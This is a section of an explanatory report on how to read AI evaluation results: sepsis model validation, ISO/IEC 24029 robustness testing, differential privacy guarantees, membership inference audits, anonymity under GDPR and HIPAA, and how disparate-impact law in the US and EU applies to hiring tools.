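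Version 2 is clearly better than the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. The first version, which more than 100 health care organisations still used as of August 2025, scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2 was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%, and it could not have worked out how many fewer from Emory's results.

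### What ISO/IEC 24029 specifies

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series, numbered 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021), is an overview of methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods for proving that a network meets a requirement for every input in a set. An attempt ends in a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

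Part 2 requires the tester to define a domain, the set of possible inputs, by clear attributes. For face images, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels. To judge whether outputs stay the same, the tester must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. Two networks can be compared accurately on this basis only if they have the same task, domain and objective. Version 1 of the sepsis model was a simpler kind of model than a neural network, but readers who applied the same rule to it would have had reason not to compare Epic's AUROC directly with Michigan's.

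The tester still chooses the attributes and how far each may vary. In one of the standard's examples, the tester proves that a picture of a car keeps its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The standard does not specify whether 5 degrees is enough for a car park camera or a moving vehicle, and the proof covers only that one picture. Proofs for all possible inputs are harder to set up because someone has to define which inputs are meaningful, which is feasible for aircraft positions but difficult for pixels. For text, one suggested attribute is maximum sentence length, which does not limit rewording.

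Part 3 will cover statistical methods, which ISO/IEC says can explore a wider range of conditions than formal methods can. ISO/IEC lists Part 3 as a draft on which voting has closed.

### Stating a robustness claim for use elsewhere

A robustness claim about artificial changes needs to state the type of change, how its size is measured, the size limit, the search method and the accuracy without any change. A claim about reworded prompts needs to list every rewording and state whether the score is an average or the worst case. A claim about natural changes needs to state the places and dates, how the outcome is defined, any local tuning and which cases were left out.

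Leaving cases out of a test can change the result considerably. At the Michigan site, version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 14, and 13% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures exclude the 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores that early. If those cases count as missed, the model caught 42% of all cases. A hospital that gets blood counts back faster would exclude fewer cases, but it can work that out only if the exclusion is reported with the result.

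With these details, an evaluator elsewhere can list the changes they expect, such as a new scanner, sicker patients or a different style of prompt, and check whether the test included them. They have to test any change it left out themselves, even if the original score was high.

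## Measuring privacy: what a guarantee or an attack score covers

Just as a robustness score depends on which changes the tester tried, a privacy figure depends on what the tester assumed an observer wants to learn, already knows and can see. Differential privacy limits what such an observer could learn, while an attack score records what one attack revealed.

### The inequality behind ε and δ

The main public guide to these guarantees is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Special Publication 800-226 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Near and Darais (2023) wrote the draft, and NIST published the final version, with more precise wording, in March 2025.

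Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise to the results of an analysis or to the steps that train a model. Call the noisy process M. Two datasets, D₁ and D₂, are neighbours if they differ in one unit of data, such as one person's records. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

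When δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with its neighbour. Seeing the output can therefore raise an observer's estimate of the odds that a record is present by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so someone who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can reach at most 1.105/2.105, or about 52.5%. At ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and at ε = 5 it is 99.3%. The limit is lower for an observer who starts with a lower probability, so someone who starts at 1% can reach at most 60% at ε = 5.

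Near and Darais describe ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations use values up to 20, but experiments show that the higher ones do not always protect people in practice.

The second parameter, δ, allows the limit set by ε to fail in rare outcomes. Near and Darais describe a process that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes their full record. This process can meet the definition if δ is above 1/n. With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁵, the definition would allow a process that publishes about ten full records on average. Near and Darais therefore recommend making δ much smaller than 1/n or, better, using a stricter variant such as zero-concentrated differential privacy, which rules out such failures.

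Developers often convert guarantees from these variants into ε and δ so that others can compare them. The developer chooses δ, and that choice changes ε. In one of Near and Darais's examples, the same guarantee becomes ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. A reader can redo the conversion only if the developer also publishes the original parameter.

Even a very small ε does not stop people from inferring things about someone from general patterns. If a differentially private study finds that most people in a town have an illness, a neighbour can guess that a resident has it, whether or not that resident took part.

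### Equal values of ε with different meanings

Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy, the amount of data by which neighbours differ, more important in many ways than ε. Suppose a taxi company publishes statistics with ε = 0.1 per trip. The limits add up when an observer wants to learn about several trips at once:

| What the observer wants to detect | Limit on ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
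|---|---|---|
| One trip | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A day with four trips | 0.4 | 59.9% |
| A person with 50 trips | 5 | 99.3% |
| A household of two such people | 10 | over 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and a real observer may learn far less. The company could lower the limit for each person to 1 by keeping at most ten of their trips, but its statistics would then leave out much of what frequent passengers do.

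Language models have the same problem. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, using an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). If a person's messages filled three sequences, the limit for that person would be 6.

*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by Damien Desfontaines, collects published guarantees. Many of them protect a "user", which can mean a device, an account or a household. Someone with two accounts may therefore have half the protection that the published ε suggests. Google once shared data on people's movements with ε = 0.66. This figure covered only whether a user had travelled between two particular areas, each about 1.3 square kilometres, in a particular week. The resulting paper did not state that unit, so readers could have assumed that the figure covered everything about a user. A clarification was published after other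 researchers pointed this out.

Which of two privacy guarantees is stronger can depend on the period considered. Desfontaines describes one process with ε = 0.2 for each user's data from one day and another with ε = 3 for each user's data from one month. For a single day, the first is stronger, with a limit of 0.2 compared with at most 3. For a whole month, adding the daily limits gives the first process a limit of 30 × 0.2 = 6, so the second is stronger, though more careful accounting could lower the 6.

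Some definitions of neighbouring datasets let them differ by adding or removing one record, while others let them differ by replacing one record with another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding one, so a guarantee of ε = 1 under the first definition may be only ε = 2 under the second. The US Census Bureau used the second definition for the 2020 census, which makes its privacy figures look weaker than they would under the first.

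An ε value also holds only if certain people are trustworthy. In the central model, an organisation collects the raw data and adds noise before publishing results, so a hacker who breaks into its server can bypass the guarantee. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before sending anything, which requires less trust but makes the results less accurate. Google's system for learning new words from its Gboard keyboard has ε = 10 in the local model and a corresponding central guarantee of ε = 0.32, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Both figures are correct because they apply to observers who see different data.

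### Adding up the losses

Each further analysis of the same data weakens the privacy guarantee. By simple addition, ten analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a combined limit of 1, often called the privacy budget. LinkedIn lets marketers query data about its users with ε = 0.15 per query, but the monthly limit for one analyst is 34.9. A limit that high guarantees almost no privacy by itself. LinkedIn also uses other measures, such as giving the same noisy answer when someone repeats a query on the same day. Two analysts who shared their answers could learn more than either one's limit allows.

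Organisations sometimes get the total wrong. OhmConnect, an energy company, shared smart meter data from a sample of its customers. Sampling strengthens privacy because an observer cannot be sure that a given customer was included. The project's technical paper multiplied the original ε of 6.8 by the sampling fraction of 0.124 and reported 0.843. Desfontaines applied the correct formula:

ε = ln(1 + 0.124 × (e^6.8 − 1)) = 4.72

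If we ignore δ, an observer who starts at 50% confidence could reach 99% rather than 70%. Even an ε of 4.72 may be too low, because the formula assumes uniform random sampling and the company may have sampled differently.

A total ε can also leave out some people or steps. In Facebook's dataset of shared web links, an ε of 1.69 covers all the counted types of action for 96.6% of users. The most active users, who contribute the most data, are the most likely to be among the other 3.4%. Facebook also used differential privacy to decide which links to include, but left that step's privacy budget out of the total.

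### Why average attack accuracy misleads

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. This can reveal something sensitive even if the attacker never sees the record's contents. For example, if a model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they were a patient there. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they were trained on, so a simple attack described in *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) guesses that a record was a member if the model's error on it is below a threshold. Other attacks first train substitute models on known records to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members.

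Researchers often summarise an attack by its average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose they test two attacks on 1,000 of each:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 600 | 50 |
| Non-members flagged | 500 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 52% |
| Share of flagged records that are members | 55% | 98% |
| The same share if only 1% of candidates are members | 1.2% | 34% |

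Attack 1 has the higher average accuracy but can't identify anyone with confidence, while Attack 2 finds 50 members and is almost always right when it names someone. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommended reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. Attack 2 has a true positive rate of 5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 50 times the rate from guessing. The last row shows that the threat also depends on the base rate, the share of candidates who are members. The 98% figure would therefore not carry over to an attacker with a longer list of candidates, of whom a smaller share were members.

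### Test sets that reveal the answer

Many of the high attack scores reported against language models came from how the test data was assembled. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers often collected likely members of the training set and non-members after a model's release, for example by taking web pages from before and after the model's training cut-off. Suppose 60% of the non-members mention events after the cut-off and no members do. Someone who labels the pages that mention those events non-members, and the rest members, is right about all the members and 60% of the non-members. That averages 80% accuracy across the two groups without using the model.

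*SoK* (2024) tested for this problem in six datasets from the research literature, using a classifier that counted words and had no access to any model. It found strong differences between members and non-members in all the datasets that researchers had assembled after a model's release. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with other simple methods that never query a model, and identified three causes:

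- Members and non-members come from different periods.
- Researchers try to recreate the original sampling procedure but do not match it exactly, as happened with the recreated ImageNet test set.
- The two sets match on average but differ in their most unusual records.

The last cause particularly affects tests at a low false positive rate, because an attack can score well by recognising only a few unusual records. Switching to this better metric therefore does not fix a bad test set.

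Membership inference attacks have done worse in fairer tests. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. One possible reason is that models train on a huge amount of text and see most of it only once, so each passage leaves little trace. Another is that many non-members, the texts outside the training data, overlap heavily with members. If a model trained on one copy of a news story, a slightly edited copy counts as a non-member, although the model may have learned nearly everything in it. The paper concludes that tests should more closely reflect the leaks people care about, such as personal details or whether a particular person's data were used.

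Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment on models they had trained themselves, which let them train comparison models with and without particular texts. The attack worked, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The largest model had a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. AUROC is also an average, so a low value does not rule out serious exposure for a few people.

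### Audits with planted records

An auditor who can influence training can avoid the problem of mismatched samples. The auditor invents 2,000 records, adds a random 1,000 to the training data and keeps the others out. Because the split is random, the two sets have no systematic differences for an attack to exploit. The auditor then trains the model and runs the attack.

The result gives a lower limit on ε. If S is the set of outputs that lead the attack to answer "member", the differential privacy inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore:

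ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

With a negligible δ, the results for Attack 2 give a lower limit on ε of ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.9. Attack 1 gives only 0.18, despite its higher average accuracy. The estimate for Attack 2 is uncertain, though, because it depends on a single false positive. With 95% limits for both rates, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.47% and the true positive rate as low as 3.9%, which reduces the lower limit on ε to about 2.1. This calculation treats the 2,000 results as independent. Results from a single trained model are not quite independent, so in that case the auditor needs a statistical method that allows for this.

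If the developer had claimed ε = 1 per record, this audit would be strong evidence that the proof or the software was wrong. Such errors happen. Near and Darais explain that a computer's rounding can erase a small amount of noise when the software adds it to a very large number.

If the developer had claimed ε = 8, the audit would be consistent with the claim but would not confirm it. A better attack might find a larger leak, and the auditor's invented records may be harder to detect than the most unusual real ones. A proof gives an upper bound on the leak and an audit gives a lower bound, so the two figures should not appear in the same column as if both measured ε.

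### When data or a model counts as anonymous

Organisations often want to use a privacy measurement to show that data protection law does not apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identified or identifiable people, but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which promotes consistent application of the GDPR across Europe, applied this distinction to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In the board's view, if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of the model's later use.

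For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or by querying it. The likelihood must be insignificant for each of those people, so an attack's average score is poor evidence. Regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost, the time, the available technology and other information they could obtain. The EDPB notes that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. A finding of anonymity may therefore not carry over when access to the model changes, even if the model itself does not.

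In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU also considered who holds the data. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. According to the court's press release on its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. Deloitte might have been unable to identify the commenters. The Board still had to tell them that it would pass on their data, because that duty depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

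The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition. An organisation that calls its data anonymous therefore needs to state who holds the data and which version of the law it applied.

Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can treat records as de-identified in two ways. It can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, exact dates and most location details smaller than a state, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". The rules set no numerical limit for that risk and do not mention ε. They apply to health care providers, insurers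 and their contractors, so they may not cover the same information in a fitness app.

The limits on dates and locations address a well-known type of attack. Near and Darais recount that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database without names by matching sex, postcode and birth date to voter records. Sweeney found that the combination of these three facts was unique for 87% of Americans. But a hospital could remove all 18 identifiers and then train a model on the records without differential privacy. The records would count as de-identified in the United States, while a European regulator would still have to ask what someone could extract from the model.

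No value of ε settles either legal question, because both depend on how likely identification is, and ε limits only how much an output can change the odds. At ε = 1, an observer who starts with a probability of 1% can reach at most 2.7%, while one who starts at 50% can reach 73%. A small ε for each trip may leave a frequent passenger exposed. A large ε does not prove that anyone can be identified, because it is only an upper limit. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures that regulators should consider, but does not treat the presence or absence of any listed measure as conclusive.

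### Reporting and registering a guarantee

Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, designed a standard "deployment card" for describing a guarantee. Based on that card and the problems above, a privacy report should state:

| Type of claim | Details to report |
|---|---|
| A guarantee | ε, δ and any original parameters; the exact unit and definition of neighbours; the period covered and whether the budget resets; who sees the raw data; how the losses add up; any people, steps or published figures it does not cover |
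| An attack or audit score | The attack and its access to the model; how the tester chose members and non-members; the score of a method that never queries the model; the true positive rate at a stated low false positive rate, with counts |
| A claim of anonymity | The law and its date; who holds the data or model; what other information they could reasonably obtain |

Public registries can make such details easier to find. Researchers proposed an "Epsilon Registry" in 2019, and OpenDP, an open-source project based at Harvard, now hosts one. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) reports that the registry had more than 30 entries by December 2025 and proposes that NIST host it. Altman and colleagues were still revising the proposal in March 2026, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*.

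The registry has three levels of disclosure, described in OpenDP's *Transparency Tiers*. The lowest requires only basic facts such as the organisation and the intended use. The second also requires the unit and ε, and the third also requires the reasons for the choices. The minimal requirements at the lowest level make it easier to join, but an entry without a unit or ε doesn't help readers judge a guarantee. The 16 practitioners Nanayakkara and colleagues studied liked the registry but worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public.

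When Nanayakkara and colleagues asked practitioners to plan a new deployment, the practitioners based their settings on similar past deployments but judged similarity in different ways. Altman and colleagues report that the few published figures are already becoming benchmarks for engineers. This could spread good practice, but copying ε alone would repeat the mistake of borrowing a fairness pass mark from another population. Desfontaines's list gives ε = 2 for both Facebook's maps of people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic and Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which also reports on travel. Google's figure covers a week of a user's data, but Facebook's covers only a day, so by simple addition Facebook's limit for a week is 14.

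## Reading a fairness result under different discrimination laws

An impact ratio can show that an employer hires one group less often than another, but not whether the employer has broken the law. That depends on why the gap arose, whether the employer can justify it and who has to prove what. Countries answer these questions differently, and the US federal government changed its answers in 2025 and 2026.

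The figures below come from *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), in which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and four other agencies explained their hiring guidelines to employers.

| | Applied | Hired | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Black applicants | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The impact ratio is 0.5. Suppose the employer used an AI tool that scores CVs.

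### Two kinds of claim in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In a disparate treatment claim, the plaintiff alleges that the employer treated people differently because of one of these characteristics. In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff challenges a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others.

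Disparate treatment and disparate impact need different measurements. Karvonen and Marks changed only the names on a CV, and a language model changed its decision. That looked like disparate treatment because only the signal of race or sex differed. The table above looks more like evidence of disparate impact, because the two groups may have had different CVs and the tool may have scored them all by the same rule.

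The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performance in the job, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the steps of such a case:

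1. The person bringing the claim shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The hiring table, like any fairness audit that reports only an impact ratio, provides evidence only for the first step, and not all the evidence that step requires. The claimant has to identify whether the gap comes from the tool or from a later interview, so an evaluator should keep separate counts for each stage. The second step requires evidence that the tool's scores predict job performance. The third requires results for other tools on the same applicants.

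### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The 1979 questions and answers on the guidelines call this a "rule of thumb" and say it is not a legal definition. It was meant to direct the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies.

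The EEOC guidelines in the federal code allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer has discouraged people in one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

The next table shows how far the ratio and statistical tests can disagree. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if hiring had nothing to do with race. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

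| White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Impact ratio | p, chi-squared test | p, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 | 12 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 24 of 40 | 6 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.054 |
| 12 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The first three rows fail the four-fifths rule, and the last passes. The last row is significant under both tests, the third under neither, and the second under only one.

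Many fairness toolkits include a "disparate impact" metric with a threshold of 0.8. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. Some US courts have relied on the four-fifths rule, so the paper goes too far in calling the metric irrelevant to such a finding, but a developer can't assume that a court will rely on it.

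Their comparison of the metric with the original rule is more useful, because it shows that the metric does not reproduce the rule. The metric divides the minority group's rate by the majority's, while the rule compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white, 70% of Asian and 45% of Black applicants. The metric gives 0.90 for Black applicants compared with white applicants, which passes. The rule gives 0.64 for Black applicants and 0.71 for white applicants, so it flags both groups.

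The metric also depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. If a tool selects 97% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.93. But the tool rejects 3% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the second group's rejection rate is more than three times the first's.

A fairness result also depends on whom it compares. In an example from Watkins and colleagues, a court considering the hiring of firefighters who serve Brooklyn could compare the women hired with the women of Brooklyn or with those of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population. Software compares whoever is in the dataset, so this choice is made by default.

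The agencies' method can also miss disparities. According to the EEOC answers, employers do not need to compare combinations such as Black women and white men, because a neutral procedure with no impact by sex or by race is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The tool described earlier that selected 60% of women from one ethnic group and 30% from the other would therefore have passed, although the answers add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. Employers also usually do not need to assess a group that makes up less than 2% of both the local labour force and the applicants.

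When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines let the agencies consider the impact of the same procedure, used in the same way, "in similar circumstances elsewhere". The guidelines do not define "similar", and Black and colleagues found that being in the same city does not ensure similar results. When they trained their mortgage models on data from one part of Boston and tested them in another, one model's gap in selection rates between men and women rose from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points, while another's rose from 1.1 to 2.7.

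### Changes to US federal policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC decided to stop investigating disparate-impact claims. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain biases.

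The EEOC's chair then asked the Justice Department whether the commission's reading of Title VII was constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel answered that it was not. Its main argument concerns incentives. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who fears a lawsuit over statistics will start making decisions by race to keep the figures balanced. The government may not discriminate by race, and in the office's view it may not pressure employers into doing so either. The opinion therefore allows disparate-impact claims only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and it reads each step of the case accordingly:

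| Step | Uniform Guidelines | 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | If hiring overall has an adverse impact, the employer examines each part | The claimant must prove that the practice itself, not outside factors, caused the gap |
| Justification | The employer usually needs a study showing that the procedure is valid for the job | The practice is presumptively job-related and need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose |
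| Alternative | Between procedures of substantially equal validity, the employer should use the one with less impact | The claimant must prove that the alternative works equally well, including on cost |

Suppose the employer in the hiring table could switch to a tool that predicts performance about as well, has an impact ratio of 0.85 and costs somewhat more. The employer should probably switch under the guidelines, but under the opinion the extra cost is enough reason not to, even though the measurements are the same.

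The opinion's complaint about paperwork is partly justified. By its count, a validity study has between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, and few small employers could produce them. But those items include how the employer measured job performance and how the scores were distributed, and an outsider would need that information to check whether the tool works.

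*Griggs* is an awkward precedent for the Office of Legal Counsel's view, because the company lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. The office replies that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read voting law's ban on discriminatory results as requiring a strong inference of intent. A court might extend that reasoning to employment, but to adopt the office's view it would also have to accept that "business necessity", the phrase Congress chose in 1991, covers practices that are merely convenient or helpful, which is far from the words' ordinary meaning.

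For now, the opinion does not bind courts or private claimants. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes an employment lawyer saying that private claimants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII. The opinion's constitutional objection also does not cover age discrimination, so it would not apply if the same tool disproportionately rejected older applicants. The office accepts that disparate-impact liability for age does not raise the same problems because age, unlike race, is not a "suspect class", a characteristic that triggers especially strict constitutional review.

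Agencies acted on the opinion within weeks. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its advice on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027, but it would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. The EEOC has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360, but does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December.

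The evidence may also become harder to find. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes the commission's vote on 8 December to end the yearly reports in which large companies gave their workers' race and sex. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may still require employers to collect such data.

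In late 2026, the legal consequences of the hiring table in the United States depend partly on who acts on it. The EEOC is unlikely to pursue the employer over the ratio alone, but a rejected applicant can still sue over it, and a judge will decide whether to follow the Justice Department's reading.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law calls the corresponding concept indirect discrimination. It covers a neutral rule or practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary (a proportionality test). Finding good staff is a legitimate aim. The CV tool is appropriate only if its scores help to find them, and necessary only if no less harmful method would work as well.

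Purpose and alternatives matter under both the EU and US tests, but the EU's "necessary" is a much stricter standard than the Justice Department's "rational". An employer who could show only that the tool was convenient would meet the standard in the department's opinion but probably fail the EU test.

The definition contains no number. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have argued that European courts set no fixed numerical threshold for disadvantage, so the legal test can't be automated by programming in a threshold. A disparity of the same size might matter more in one case than another because of what is at stake, who is being compared or how strong the justification is.

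Developers need a number to decide when to stop adjusting a model, but it doesn't have to be a legal threshold. They can use it as the US agencies did in 1979, as a signal to look more closely, and then record the tool's purpose, its validity and the alternatives they tried. They should not call a system lawful just because it meets the number. The draft European standard on bias also leaves the choice of number to the provider (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*).

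### Facebook's job advertisements

Authorities in different countries have handled similar evidence about who sees job advertisements on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements that did not target either sex and recorded who saw them. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. Earlier investigations had found similar patterns in Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

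These percentages give the share of viewers who were women, whereas a selection rate is the share of eligible women who became viewers. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanic advertisement, women saw it at about 0.06 times the rate men did (6/94). The ratio would reach 0.8 only if women made up about 7% or less of eligible users. The ratio is so far below any plausible pass mark that the choice of mark hardly matters.

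The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights gave its opinion on 18 February 2025 in a case brought by the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, and Global Witness. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that the institute found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. According to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the institute also said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this.

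France's equality watchdog, the Defender of Rights, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta deliver job advertisements without discrimination and gave the company three months to report what it had done. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that Meta disagreed with the decision and said it was considering its options.

Meta argued in France that its algorithm tries to reach the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. The comparison fits the commercial aim, but it is weaker on necessity, because anyone can buy the sports magazine, whereas a woman on Facebook cannot know about a mechanic's job if the system never shows it to her. Interest is also a proxy label of the kind discussed earlier. A system that learns from past clicks will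 learn who has usually looked for each kind of job, not who could do it or would apply if asked.

The four-fifths rule could miss this problem. Suppose 1,000 people see the mechanic advertisement, 940 men and 60 women, and a tenth of each group applies. The employer receives applications from 94 men and 6 women and hires half of each group, 47 men and 3 women. The impact ratio is 1 because the rule compares hiring rates only among applicants, and most women never had the chance to apply. The guidelines do account for employers who discourage applicants from one group, but here the platform decided who saw the advertisement. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, so a US claimant would first have to show that the law applies to the platform.

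An authority in any country could use the same record of the test, but it would have to answer the legal questions for itself:

| Facts that authorities could share | Questions each has to answer under its own law |
|---|---|
| The advertisement's text, dates and targeting settings | Does the law cover a platform as well as the employer? |
| How many men and women saw it, and how many could have | How large a disadvantage counts? |
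| What the algorithm predicts and from what data | Does reaching interested people justify the gap? |
| Results of delivering the same advertisement in other ways | Who has to prove that a better method exists? |
| | What may the authority order or recommend? |

Even the facts in the left-hand column carry over less well than the design of the test. The 93% and 6% describe French users, so the Dutch institute could not have taken them as figures for the Netherlands.

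### When correcting a gap may be unlawful

Suppose the employer in the hiring table wants an impact ratio of at least 0.8 but still has only 60 jobs. It could hire 42 white applicants instead of 48, and 18 Black applicants instead of 12, for a ratio of 0.86. Six white applicants who would have been hired under the original scores would then be rejected.

One standard fairness method sets a different score threshold for each group. This is usually illegal in US hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race or sex. A US employer that uses the tool as an employment test may therefore be unable to use a method that did well in the benchmark comparisons described earlier.

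Changing a selection process after seeing its results is also legally risky. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have been liable. A low impact ratio alone does not provide that basis, since the employer might have been able to justify the exam.

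The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, treating even a change that never mentions race as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Applied to AI, this view would threaten the search for a less discriminatory model, even if every candidate model applies the same rule to everyone. It is also hard to reconcile with the opinion's own third step, under which an employer can lose a case by refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. Yet an employer that adopts the alternative because of its smaller impact has acted for a purpose the opinion treats as discriminatory.

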